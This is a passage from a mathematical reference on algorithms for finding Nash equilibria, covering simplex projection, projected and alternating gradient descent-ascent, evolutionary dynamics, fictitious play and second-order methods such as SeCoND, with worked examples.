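Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of n log n operations. Dai and Chen (2022), in *Distributed Projections onto a Simplex*, trace the sorting-based method to Held, Wolfe and Crowder, who published it in 1974. A full sort isn't necessary, though, because τ depends only on which entries exceed it and on their sum.

Selection methods use this fact. They pick a pivot value, add up the entries above it, subtract 1 and divide by the number of those entries. If the result is larger than the pivot, τ is too, and the entries below the pivot can be discarded. Otherwise all the entries above the pivot belong to the support, so the algorithm keeps their sum and count and searches among the rest. Duchi and colleagues popularized a version with random pivots in 2008 and stated that its expected running time is linear in n. Condat's preprint *Fast Projection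 onto the Simplex and the l1 Ball* corrects this claim. Their version removes only one copy of the pivot at a time, so an input like (0, …, 0, 1) takes quadratic time, and inputs with many equal zeros are common when solutions are sparse. Removing all copies at once restores the linear expected time. Kiwiel uses the median as pivot, which makes the worst case linear as well, but the routine that guarantees finding the median in linear time is slow in practice.

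Michelot's 1986 method needs no pivots. It computes the threshold as if all entries stayed positive, drops the entries at or below it, and repeats with the rest until nothing drops out. On v, it gets 0.1, drops the third entry, gets 0.2 and stops. It replaces the rescaling in the tempting repair with a second subtraction. It is also Newton's method applied to φ(t) = 1, since each new threshold solves the equation on the current straight piece of φ. Condat's method updates the threshold during a pass, as it reads the entries. On v, it starts from 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, moves to 0.2 on reading 0.5, and skips the third entry.

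Perez, Barlaud and colleagues (2019), in *A filtered bucket-clustering method for projection onto the simplex*, split the entries into many buckets in each round instead of two. They choose each entry's bucket from its digits as the computer stores them. With 256 buckets and 64-bit numbers, eight rounds are always enough.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | n log n | n log n |
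| Random pivot | n² | n |
| Median pivot | n | n |
| Michelot | n² | n |
| Condat | n² | n |
| Buckets, fixed-precision numbers | n | n |

The averages assume independent, uniformly distributed entries. Dai and Chen proved those for Michelot's and Condat's methods. They also showed how to split the work between processors. If projecting only part of the vector makes an entry zero, that entry is also zero in the full projection, so each processor can discard entries on its own.

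The fastest published code is by Secchin and Silva (2026), from *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem*. It runs Newton's method from Condat's starting threshold. On one thread it is generally faster than Condat's C program, and on several threads it is faster than Dai and Chen's parallel version for large inputs. On one thread, projecting a vector with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 takes about a microsecond for 1,000 entries and about 70 milliseconds for 100 million. Extra threads don't help below about 10,000 entries. In a gradient method for regression, Secchin and Silva also tried starting each projection from the support of the previous one. This helped a lot late in the run when the solution was sparse and its support had nearly settled, but not at all when the solution was dense and the support kept changing.

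For most matrix games, the choice of projection algorithm hardly matters. If both players have n actions and the payoff matrix A has no special structure, computing Ay takes n² multiplications, far more work than sorting n numbers.

### Projecting a direction and projecting a point

Subtracting the mean from a gradient is also a projection, Π, and is easy to confuse with P. Π is linear and acts on directions, while P acts on points and is only piecewise linear. This matters if the players estimate their gradients from sampled play, because averaging before or after applying Π gives the same result, which is not true of P in general.

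Adding a constant to every entry of v raises τ by the same constant and leaves P(v) unchanged. Hence

P(x − γg) = P(x − γΠg),

and subtracting the mean before a projected step is harmless but redundant. It also means that projected methods take the same steps if one adds a constant to the whole payoff matrix. If x − γΠg has no negative entry, it is already in the simplex and P leaves it alone, so the two projections then give the same step. They differ as soon as the step crosses a face.

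On a face, an intermediate operation is to project a direction onto the tangent cone. This projection subtracts a level a, which sorting also finds. The procedure in the appendix of *Load Balancing with Network Latencies via Distributed Gradient Descent* (2025) starts from the average of all the entries. While the smallest remaining entry among the unused actions is below the average, it removes that entry and recomputes the average. For payoffs (1, 2, 0) at (0.7, 0.3, 0), the average is 1, so the third entry is removed and the level is the new average, 1.5.

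On a simplex, a projected step follows the tangent direction up to some positive step size γ, then changes direction. With payoffs (1, 2, 3) at (0.7, 0.3, 0), the tangent direction is (−1, 0, 1), and the projected point moves along it until γ = 0.7, where it reaches (0, 0.3, 0.7). The first action then has probability zero, and the point moves along the edge between the other two, passing (0, 0.15, 0.85) at γ = 1. At γ = 1.3 it reaches the best response (0, 0, 1) and stays there for all larger steps.

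### The derivative and its jumps

As long as the support S of P(v) doesn't change, τ is the sum of the entries in S, minus 1, divided by the number s of actions in S. Differentiating pᵢ = vᵢ − τ gives

∂pᵢ/∂vⱼ = (1 if i = j, otherwise 0) − 1/s for i and j both in S,

and zero for all other pairs. Call this matrix D. For the support {1, 2} of three actions it is

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
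| **p₁** | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| **p₂** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **p₃** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D sets the entries for unused actions to zero and subtracts the mean of the remaining entries from each of them. It preserves the s − 1 independent directions along the face and maps the other n − s + 1 to zero. The normal cone there also has dimension n − s + 1. Since D never lengthens a vector and P is continuous, P never moves two points further apart.

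The derivative of the projection jumps where an entry of v equals τ. For example, let v = (0.9, 0.5, t). For t below 0.2, the projection is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and doesn't change with t. For t just above 0.2, the third action gets positive probability, and the projection changes at rate (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). The projection is still continuous, since both formulas give (0.7, 0.3, 0) at t = 0.2.

Local convergence proofs depend on this. One projected step maps z to P(z − γω(z)), where P handles each player's strategy separately, with its own τ. Near an equilibrium z\* where every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use, the supports of the projected points are fixed, and the derivative of the step is

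D(I − γJ),

with J the game Jacobian at z\* and D built from one block per player. If all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, a method that starts close enough to z\* converges to it. At a strict pure equilibrium s = 1 for every player, so D is zero and a projected step from any nearby point lands exactly on the equilibrium.

If an unused action ties with those in use, z\* − γω(z\*) lies exactly where the projection's derivative jumps, so different linear maps apply on different sides. Checking the eigenvalues of each map is not enough, because alternating between two maps that each shrink errors in the long run can still make errors grow.

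Where the projection's derivative jumps, the projection still has a one-sided derivative in each direction, and some proofs need only that. Yaji and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A bi-convex optimization problem to compute Nash equilibrium in n-player games*, minimize a function of the players' strategies and of a joint distribution over action combinations. The function is zero exactly at Nash equilibria. They run projected gradient descent with shrinking steps. To prove convergence, they follow the continuous path whose velocity is the one-sided derivative of the projection and show that the function never increases along it. The method converges to points where changing the strategies alone or the joint distribution alone doesn't lower the function, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. In their simulations, including rock-paper-scissors, the method reached Nash equilibria.

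### Fixed points and the natural residual

For any step size γ > 0, a projected step leaves z unchanged exactly when z is a first-order Nash equilibrium. By the condition for nearest points, z = P(z − γω(z)) holds exactly when (z − γω(z)) − z = −γω(z) lies in the normal cone N(z). Because N(z) is a cone, this is equivalent to −ω(z) ∈ N(z). This holds for any closed convex feasible set, with or without an interior. In a normal-form game, the fixed points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

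Away from equilibrium, the distance that one projected step moves the point is the natural residual,

r(z) = ‖z − P(z − γω(z))‖.

Soleymani and colleagues instead use the larger of the two players' distances, which differs from r by a factor of at most √2.

The residual depends on the step size γ, so it means little unless γ is also given. In rock-paper-scissors, when player 1 plays (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and player 2 plays each move with probability 1/3, the duality gap is 1/4, and the residual is about 0.035 for γ = 0.1 and 0.35 for γ = 1.

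A small residual does guarantee a small gap. Let p be the projected point. The condition for nearest points gives ω · (p − w) ≤ (z − p) · (p − w)/γ for every feasible w, with ω evaluated at z. Adding ω · (z − p) to both sides and bounding each inner product by the product of the lengths gives

ω · (z − w) ≤ r(z) (‖ω‖ + d/γ),

where d is the largest distance between two feasible profiles, which is 2 for a pair of simplices. In a zero-sum game the largest value of the left side is the duality gap. For the rock-paper-scissors example with γ = 0.1 the bound is 0.72, almost three times the true gap.

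Unlike the tangent-space gradient, the natural residual is reliable on faces. It is zero at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and because it changes continuously, it goes to zero as the players approach that equilibrium. If one player cooperates with a small probability ε against a defector, one projected step removes that probability, and the player's share of the residual is ε√2. The tangent residual, which is the length of the tangent part of −ω, stays at about 0.71 for that player for every positive ε and is zero only at ε = 0.

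## Gradient descent-ascent with projection

Projected gradient descent-ascent (projected GDA) repeats one step,

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − γω(zₖ)),

whose fixed points in a normal-form game are exactly the Nash equilibria. That says nothing about whether the steps lead to one, and in matching pennies they lead away from it.

### Matching pennies by hand

Let u = p − 1/2 and v = q − 1/2 be the players' deviations from the fair coin. Player 1's gradient is (2v, −2v) and player 2's payoffs are (2u, −2u). Since each player's probabilities keep summing to 1, all the projection ever does is clip a probability to the range from 0 to 1. Away from the faces, one step is

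u′ = u − 2γv,  v′ = v + 2γu.

Squaring and adding gives u′² + v′² = (1 + 4γ²)(u² + v²), since the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore turns the point around the equilibrium by a fixed angle and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 4γ²). For γ = 0.1, the angle is 11.3° and the factor is about 1.02. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, at distance 0.1, the point takes about 82 steps, or 2.6 turns, to reach distance 0.5, the distance from the equilibrium to the faces. A smaller step size only delays this, to about 8,050 steps for γ = 0.01.

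At step 86 the play first crosses a face.

| Step | p | q before projection | q after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.246 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 86 | 0.339 | −0.016 | 0 |
| 87 | 0.439 | −0.032 | 0 |
| 88 | 0.539 | −0.012 | 0 |
| 89 | 0.639 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Player 2 now always shows tails, so player 1, who wants the coins to differ, adds 0.1 to p, the probability of heads, at every step. While p is below 1/2, player 2's gradient step would take q below 0, and the projection returns it to 0. Once p passes 1/2, player 2 prefers heads and (p, q) leaves the face q = 0. It then moves to the face p = 1, follows it past its midpoint, and continues around the square.

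After the iterate first hits a face, it stays at least 0.5 from the center, because every point on a face is at least that far away and steps that cross no face only increase the distance. The duality gap in this game is 2(|u| + |v|), so from then on it is at least 1, which is half its largest possible value. This holds for every fixed step size and every start other than the equilibrium.

Larger zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium z\* behave similarly. There ω(z) · (z − z\*) = 0 at every z, because a player who uses a fully mixed equilibrium strategy gets exactly the value of the game against anything. A step that crosses no face therefore gives

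‖zₖ₊₁ − z\*‖² = ‖zₖ − z\*‖² + γ²‖Πω(zₖ)‖²,

and the distance can only grow. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, cite a 2018 theorem of Bailey and Piliouras that covers a wider family of methods with constant step sizes, all of which move away from fully mixed equilibria and towards the relative boundary. A strict pure equilibrium is a different matter, since a projected step from any nearby point lands on it.

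### Why the average does better

While the iterates in matching pennies stay off the faces, u changes by −2γv at each step, so the sum of v over T steps is (u₀ − u_T)/(2γ). Since u can't change by more than 1, the average of v is at most 1/(2γT) in size. Player 2's strategy may be far from the fair coin at every step, but the deviations cancel as play cycles. Each time clipping occurs, the change in u differs slightly from −2γv, which is why the general guarantee has a second term.

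To prove the general guarantee, take any feasible w. Projection never moves two points further apart and leaves w where it is, so

‖zₖ₊₁ − w‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − w‖² − 2γ ω(zₖ) · (zₖ − w) + γ²‖ω(zₖ)‖².

Add these inequalities for T steps. The distances cancel in pairs except the first and the last, and dropping the last gives

Σₖ ω(zₖ) · (zₖ − w) ≤ ‖z₀ − w‖²/(2γ) + (γ/2) Σₖ ‖ω(zₖ)‖².

For the worst w, the left side is the players' total regret, meaning how much more they would have earned had each played the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a zero-sum game ω is linear and ω(z) · z = 0, so the total regret divided by T is exactly the duality gap of the average strategies z̄. Two profiles are at most 2 apart, so if G bounds the length of ω,

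gap(z̄) ≤ 2/(γT) + γG²/2.

For matching pennies, G = 2, and with γ = 0.1 the bound is 20/T + 0.2. Only the first term shrinks as T grows, so the step size must depend on T for the whole bound to go to zero. The bound is smallest at γ = 2/(G√T), where it equals 2G/√T. For 10,000 steps of matching pennies, this gives γ = 0.01 and a gap of at most 0.04.

### The projection dynamic

As the step size shrinks to zero, with time rescaled to match, projected GDA becomes a differential equation in which the players move along the projection of −ω onto the tangent cone. Economists call it the projection dynamic. Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, trace it to Nagurney and Zhang's work on transportation networks. They study it for a large population in which each member uses one action, x lists the share using each action, and F(x) lists the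 actions' payoffs.

In matching pennies the equation is u̇ = −2v, v̇ = 2u, and play moves around a circle centered at the equilibrium. A GDA step moves a short distance along the tangent to that circle and so ends slightly outside it, which gives the factor √(1 + 4γ²).

On a face, the tangent cone lets an unused action enter only when its payoff exceeds the average payoff of the actions in use. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if 80% of a population plays paper and 20% plays scissors, paper earns −0.2 and scissors 0.8, an average of 0.3. Rock would earn −0.6, so it stays out while scissors grows at the expense of paper. Once more than half the population plays scissors, rock's payoff exceeds the average and the population leaves the edge for the relative interior. It then follows a circle of radius 1/√6, the largest that fits in the triangle. Every solution that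 starts outside this circle ends up on it, so solutions from different starting points can merge, and one can't then trace the path back to its start.

The velocity jumps at the faces, so the standard theorems on differential equations don't apply. Lahkar and Sandholm show that there is still exactly one forward solution from each starting point, and that the only rest points are Nash equilibria. They prove convergence from every start in potential games, where a single function describes everyone's incentives, and in a class of games where each player's advantage shrinks as more players seek it. Zero-sum games are the limiting case of that second class, and in them the distance to a fully mixed equilibrium stays constant except at a face. In rock-paper-scissors, the population spirals in to the even mix when a win is worth 3 and a loss −2. When a win is worth 2 and a loss −3, every start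 other than the even mix leads to a loop that runs partly along the edges.

The replicator dynamic, the best-known equation of evolutionary game theory, treats faces quite differently. It sets

ẋᵢ = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − Σₖ xₖFₖ(x)),

so an action's percentage growth rate is its payoff minus the population's average. An action with share zero has growth zero whatever it would earn, and *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) states this as a lemma: a solution that starts on a face stays on it. In the example without rock, the replicator population goes to all scissors and stops there, although a single rock player would beat everyone. Nor can a solution reach a face in finite time from the relative interior. Lequyer and Cojocaru (2021), in *The Replicator Dynamics of Generalized Nash Games*, rewrite the equation as a sum of flows along the edges of the simplex,

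ẋ = Σ xᵢxⱼ (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ),

with one term for each pair of actions and eᵢ the pure strategy i. The weight xᵢxⱼ fades to zero as either action disappears. This makes the equation continuous, at the price of rest points that are not equilibria.

The ability to leave a face can let an action survive even though another always does better. In *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic*, Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar (2008) add a fourth action, Twin, to the version of rock-paper-scissors in which losses outweigh wins. Twin does what scissors does but always earns 0.1 less. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of Twin to scissors keeps falling, and Twin dies out from any start where all actions are in use. Under the projection dynamic, Twin's share minus that of scissors falls at a rate of 0.1, but only while both actions are in use. After Twin's share reaches zero, the share of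 scissors can often keep falling, which narrows the gap between them. Twin then reappears when scissors becomes profitable again. Sandholm and colleagues prove that the population can settle into a permanent loop in which Twin's share swings between 0 and about 36%.

### Letting the players take turns

In alternating GDA, player 1 moves first and player 2 responds to the new strategy:

x′ = P(x − γAy),  y′ = P(y + γAᵀx′).

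For matching pennies, the only change is that the update for v uses u′ instead of u, so v′ = v + 2γu′. This stops the spiral. Away from the faces, u² + v² − 2γuv stays exactly constant, so the play follows an ellipse. With γ = 0.1 and the start at p = 0.6, q = 0.5, the distance from equilibrium always stays between 0.095 and 0.105, and the play never meets a face. The calculation for the average then needs no correction, and the average deviations are at most about 1/T.

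The last iterate still doesn't converge, because it keeps circling. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, start matching pennies at p = 3/4, q = 1/2 and show that the gap of the last iterate stays at 1/2 or more for every step size γ up to 1/2. But the gap of the average (or "ergodic") iterate is at most 5/(4γT). Making the last iterate converge requires a different step, such as the extragradient or optimistic step.

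Three theorems extend the 1/T rate for averages to other matrix games. Below, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, and m is the smallest probability in a fully mixed equilibrium. For equilibria that leave some actions unused, δ is either the smallest positive probability or 1/‖A‖ times the smallest payoff gap between a player's used and unused actions, whichever is smaller.

| Game and start | Step size | Gap of the average after T steps |
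|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed equilibrium, any start | γ ≤ m/‖A‖ | (9 + 4γ‖A‖)/(γT) |
| Any game, start near an equilibrium with the largest support | γ ≤ 1/(2‖A‖) | (9 + 7γ‖A‖ + δ²/128)/(γT) |
| Any game, any start | γ ≤ δ/(2√2‖A‖) | 15/(2γT) |

The first two step-size limits are from *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent–Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026), and the third is the theorem of the paper on global convergence. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the third. For matching pennies, where ‖A‖ = 2, the limits are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.088.

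All three proofs have to deal with collisions, the steps in which the projection cuts a positive probability to zero. Without collisions the 1/T rate follows almost directly, as it did for matching pennies. Each collision adds a positive error to the bound, and the average converges at rate 1/T if the errors have a finite sum. To show that they do, the proofs follow the energy

V = ‖x − x\*‖² + ‖y − y\*‖² − γ(x − x\*)ᵀA(y − y\*),

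which in matching pennies is twice the constant quantity above.

When the equilibrium is fully mixed and γ ≤ m/‖A‖, each collision lowers the energy by at least as much as it adds to the error. A step can take an action's probability to zero only if that probability was already small, and the condition on γ ensures that it was below the action's equilibrium probability. The total fall in energy is bounded, so the errors have a finite sum. In a run of rock-paper-scissors with γ = 0.01, starting from rock against paper, the play first hit the faces repeatedly while the energy fell. It then settled into a loop inside the triangle that touched no face, and from then on the gap of the average shrank like 1/T.

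If the equilibrium gives an action zero probability, no step size is small enough for this argument, and the energy can rise. In a random 3 × 3 game without a fully mixed equilibrium, play approached the face containing the equilibrium but kept leaving it after touching it, even late in the run. The local theorem avoids this problem by assuming that play starts close to the equilibrium, with almost no probability on the unused actions. From there, those probabilities can only shrink and the others stay at δ/2 or more, so the energy rises by no more than δ²/128 in total.

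The global theorem also uses the energy lost when a player puts probability on an action that is strictly worse at equilibrium, which is proportional to how much worse the action is. For small enough steps, this loss and the loss from collisions on actions the equilibrium uses together outweigh the errors, apart from a bounded remainder. The argument needs an equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse than those in use, and Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that every matrix game has one.

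The drawback is that γ depends on δ, which can be tiny and isn't known before the game is solved. With the largest allowed step, the global bound is about 21‖A‖/(δT). For simultaneous updates, the bound 2G/√T is at most 2.8‖A‖/√T, which is smaller until T reaches about 56/δ², or more than half a million steps if δ = 0.01. For games with a fully mixed equilibrium, Nan and colleagues also give a rule that adapts the step size without knowing the equilibrium and keeps the 1/T rate.

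In practice the advantage shows up sooner than these bounds suggest. The same paper compares the two versions on random games with between 10 × 20 and 60 × 120 actions and six kinds of random payoffs, running each for a million steps with γ = 0.01. The gap of the alternating version's average fell like 1/T after a slow start. The simultaneous version did not converge at this step size, as expected from the term γG²/2.

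### Fictitious play and very large steps

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses no step size or projection. In each round, each player chooses a single action that is a best response to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in every zero-sum game the averages approach the set of equilibria.

With a very large step size, one kind of gradient method becomes fictitious play. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study a version of gradient descent in which each player keeps a running total S of the payoffs of every action and plays P(γS), the projection of γS onto the simplex, where γ is the step size. As long as every probability stays positive, this takes the same steps as projected GDA. When a step crosses a face, projected GDA discards the part beyond the face, but the running total keeps it. By the projection formula, P(γS) is a pure strategy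 exactly when the leading action's total is at least 1/γ ahead of the next. For large γ this is nearly always true, so the player chooses the action with the highest total payoff, as in fictitious play.

The resulting guarantees apply to a family of games that generalize rock-paper-scissors. The actions form a ring in which each beats one neighbor and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ. If both players start from the same strategy, the total regret of fictitious play grows no faster than √T, however the players break ties. The same holds for gradient descent with a large enough constant step, from almost every such start. The gap of the average strategies is therefore O(1/√T). The proof shows that play cycles regularly through the actions, which the large step ensures for gradient descent, and uses this to bound the regret.

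For zero-sum games in general, the known guarantee for fictitious play is far weaker. Robinson's argument gives a gap that shrinks like T^(−1/(2n − 2)) with n actions per player, which is T^(−1/18) for ten actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always falls like 1/√T. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 with an example in which the payoff matrix is the identity and ties are broken deliberately to slow convergence.

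Robinson's theorem also leaves open where in the set of equilibria the averages go. If there is only one equilibrium, as in matching pennies, they converge to it. If a player has many equilibrium strategies, Moon shows that the player's average may never settle on any of them. The theorem has four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action.
- Player 1's equilibrium strategies fill a region of full dimension within the simplex.
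- All of them are fully mixed.
- Player 1's average starts outside that region, which includes the usual case of starting with no history.

Player 1's average then can't converge to a point, whatever rule the players use to break ties.

The coin game with a flat payment of 1/4 satisfies the conditions, with the collector as player 1. Suppose the collector's average probability of heads is in the equilibrium range, between 1/4 and 3/4, and heads has the better record so far. The payer chooses the flat payment, which adds the same 1/4 to the records of heads and tails. Heads therefore stays ahead, the collector keeps playing it, and the average rises past 3/4. The payer then switches to tails, which eventually makes tails the collector's better action and brings the average back down. In Moon's simulation, the average was still swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4 after 10,000 rounds.

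This rules out a limit inside the region. To rule out a limit on its edge, Moon counts the rounds in which player 2 departs from the equilibrium action. In these rounds, player 1's actions never all earn the same payoff, so differences arise between their total payoffs. But if player 1's average converged to a fully mixed strategy, player 1 would have to keep returning to every action, and each return would require player 2 to depart often enough to close the difference. The number of departures would then have to grow faster than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

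Moon's simulations do not settle the cases outside the theorem. In one game, the equilibrium strategies form a line segment in the triangle, and some runs seemed to settle near its midpoint while others kept drifting along it. In another, the region of equilibria touches the relative boundary, and whether the average seemed to converge depended on the starting point. The bounds for GDA do not show whether its averages converge either, because a small duality gap only means that the average is close to some equilibrium, and that equilibrium can change from step to step.

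## A second-order method with separate interior and boundary steps

In a normal-form game, every fixed point of projected GDA is a Nash equilibrium, but the method may not converge to one. When payoffs are curved, GDA can also converge, from every nearby start, to a point where one player could gain by deviating. Second-order methods use the game Jacobian J to distinguish these points from equilibria. This is easiest to see without constraints.

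### Stable points that are not equilibria

Near a point z\* with ω(z\*) = 0, one GDA step multiplies the deviation z − z\* by I − γJ. For small γ, deviations die out if every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. In a zero-sum game J splits into two pieces,

J = S + K,

where S contains each player's own second derivatives (∇²ₓₓf for the minimizer, −∇²ᵧᵧf for the maximizer) and K contains the mixed ones. S is symmetric and K is antisymmetric, so dᵀKd = 0 for every real d. At a strict local equilibrium where both players' costs curve upward, S is positive definite. All eigenvalues of J then have positive real parts whatever K is, and the equilibrium attracts GDA.

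The converse fails. Let x minimize and y maximize

f = x² + 2xy + ½y².

At the origin J = [[2, 2], [−2, −1]], with eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 1.32i, so the origin attracts GDA. But if x stays at 0, y's payoff is ½y², which makes the origin y's worst choice. When y increases to raise its payoff, x decreases, because x's best response is −y. Once x is low enough, y's payoff rises if y moves back toward 0. Since x's cost curves more sharply in x than y's payoff does in y, x reacts fast enough to keep y from diverging.

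Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, give the general pattern for two players with scalar actions. The Jacobian [[a, c], [−c, −b]] with a, b > 0 cannot belong to a local equilibrium. But the point is still stable, because both eigenvalues have positive real parts, when b < a and the mixed derivatives are large enough that c² > ab.

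Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can converge to points that are not local equilibria even from a random start. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that, for small enough steps, GDA converges to linearly unstable points only from a set of starts with measure zero. The stable points include every local equilibrium with definite curvature, but for some functions they include other points too. Letting one player move faster doesn't fix this in general. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) shows that for any fixed ratio between the players' speeds, some function has a stable point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

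### Local symplectic surgery

If K is what holds the bad points in place, one can try to remove it. The method of Mazumdar and colleagues, local symplectic surgery, follows the flow ż = −h(z) with

h = ½ (ω + Jᵀ(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀω).

Here λ is a small non-negative function of z that is zero only where ω is zero. It keeps the inverse defined where J is singular. Near a critical point z\* with J invertible, ω is approximately J(z − z\*) and the second term is approximately Jᵀ(z − z\*). The sum is

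h ≈ ½(J + Jᵀ)(z − z\*) = S(z − z\*),

and K has dropped out. For the function above, S has entries 2 and −1 on its diagonal, so y now moves away from the origin.

By the theorem, the points that attract this flow are exactly the local equilibria with definite curvature, provided that no eigenvalue of J at a critical point has zero real part and that the added term never exactly cancels ω elsewhere. Because S is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, so the flow approaches an equilibrium without spiraling.

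Inverting a matrix at each step would take too much computation for large problems. A practical version instead keeps a second vector v that approximates (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀω, and updates it by gradient steps on the corresponding least-squares problem, using a faster schedule than for z. This requires only products of J with vectors, so the computation is of the same order as for GDA.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the flow on

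f = e^(−0.01(x² + y²)) ((0.3x² + y)² + (0.5y² + x)²),

which has four points that attract GDA, three of them local equilibria. GDA reached all four, depending on the start, while the new flow reached only the three equilibria. Started near the fourth point, it moved off and ended at an equilibrium. The guarantee concerns neighborhoods of critical points. It doesn't rule out cycles elsewhere, and it gives no rate of convergence.

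### Discrete-time Nash dynamics

Gupta and colleagues set out to get a rate. Their unconstrained method, discrete-time Nash dynamics (DND), is built directly as an iteration. In the notation used here, its step is zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αg(zₖ) with

g = (J + Jᵀ + B)⁻¹ (JᵀJ + E)⁻¹ Jᵀω.

E is a regularization that makes JᵀJ + E invertible. B adds a constant bₓ to the diagonal of player 1's block and bᵧ to the diagonal of player 2's.

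The right-hand part, (JᵀJ + E)⁻¹Jᵀω, is a Gauss-Newton step. With E = 0 and J invertible, it equals J⁻¹ω, the ordinary Newton step for solving ω = 0. Newton's method can converge to any kind of critical point, including ones a player wants to leave, and the factor in front corrects for that. J + Jᵀ is 2S, so it has one block per player, 2∇²ₓₓf and −2∇²ᵧᵧf. A negative eigenvalue in a player's block means that the player's cost curves downward in some direction, and dividing by that eigenvalue reverses the Newton step in that direction.

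At a critical point with E = 0, the derivative of the step is

I − α(J + Jᵀ + B)⁻¹,

whose eigenvalues are 1 − α/μ, with μ running over the eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ + B. A positive μ gives a factor below 1 in size as long as α < 2μ. A negative μ gives 1 + α/|μ|, which is always above 1. If B is small enough not to change any signs, the point therefore attracts when both players' own curvature is positive, and repels when either player has a direction of negative curvature. For f = x² + 2xy + ½y² with B = 0, one step multiplies x by 1 − α/4 and y by 1 + α/2.

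Gupta and colleagues prove that DND converges only to local Nash equilibria, and that its rate near them is linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. They also interpret a version of the method as a modified Gauss-Newton algorithm that converges superlinearly to the neighborhood of a point satisfying the first-order conditions.

All of this applies only to points where ω = 0, and other second-order methods share the restriction. For example, *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) limits its convergence analysis to equilibria in the interior of the feasible set and notes that boundary equilibria would need a variational inequality. In the usual coordinates, the probability simplex has no interior, so mixed strategies have no interior equilibria.

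### The constrained method on a disc

SeCoND, the constrained method of Gupta and colleagues, does cover boundaries. If the current point is in the interior of the feasible set, the method takes a DND step and projects:

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − αg).

If the point is on the boundary, the method first replaces g by its component along ω:

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − αcω), with c = (g · ω)/‖ω‖².

ω replaces g because the first-order conditions at a boundary are conditions on ω. A step along −ω followed by projection leaves a first-order equilibrium unchanged, whereas a step along −g followed by projection generally moves away from it.

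In the experiment on the disc of radius 5, the path kept moving along the rim because −ω was not parallel to the constraint gradient. This doesn't explain why the path later went back inside, since a point can slide along the rim forever if −ω always has an outward component.

A small game separates the two. It is original to this reference. On the same disc, let

f = ½(x − 4)² + 2(x − 4)y − ½y²,

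whose equilibrium is (4, 0). Write D = (x − 4, y) for the deviation. Then J = [[1, 2], [−2, 1]], J + Jᵀ = 2I, and with E = B = 0 the DND step is g = D/2. Each interior step with α = 1 halves the distance to the equilibrium along a straight line. On the rim, c = 1/10 everywhere, so the boundary step is projected GDA with step size α/10.

The point starts on the rim at (0, −5) with α = 1. The vector −ω there is (14, −3), which points mostly sideways and slightly outward, so the point slides along the rim.

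| Step | Point | Angle on the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −5) | −90° |
| 1 | (1.28, −4.83) | −75° |
| 4 | (3.62, −3.45) | −44° |
| 8 | (4.71, −1.67) | −20° |
| 12 | (4.98, −0.45) | −5° |
| 13 | (4.97, −0.21) | inside |

The path stays on this rim for twelve steps, even though −ω is not parallel to the constraint gradient anywhere on it. If n is the outward normal, n · ω changes sign at about −7°, after which −ω points inward. The path leaves the rim soon after, overshooting a little because the steps are finite. So the return depends on −ω turning inward and on c being positive, while the lack of parallelism only guarantees some movement.

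The detour was also unnecessary, because at (0, −5) the DND direction −g = (2, 2.5) points into the disc. DND would have gone straight to the equilibrium, halving the distance at every step. The boundary rule discards that direction and keeps a multiple of −ω, which points outward here.

### When only the boundary step runs

On a simplex in its usual coordinates, the interior test never succeeds, and every step of SeCoND has the form

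zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − αcₖω(zₖ)).

This is projected GDA with a step size αcₖ that changes from step to step. J affects the step only through cₖ, a single number that multiplies both players' gradients. DND repels iterates from the stable points of GDA that are not equilibria by reversing one player's direction and leaving the other's unchanged. A single multiplier can't do this, so those points become stable again.

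The following example is also original to this reference. Let x and y be strategies over two actions each, s = (x₁ − x₂)/2 and t = (y₁ − y₂)/2, and let x minimize and y maximize

f = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(y₁ + y₂)² − ½s² + 2st − (3/2)t².

On the simplex the first two terms are ½ and −½ and cancel, so they never affect the players. They do affect ω and J. At uniform play, where s = t = 0,

ω = (1, 1, 1, 1),

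and −ω is normal to the feasible set. Uniform play is thus a first-order Nash equilibrium.

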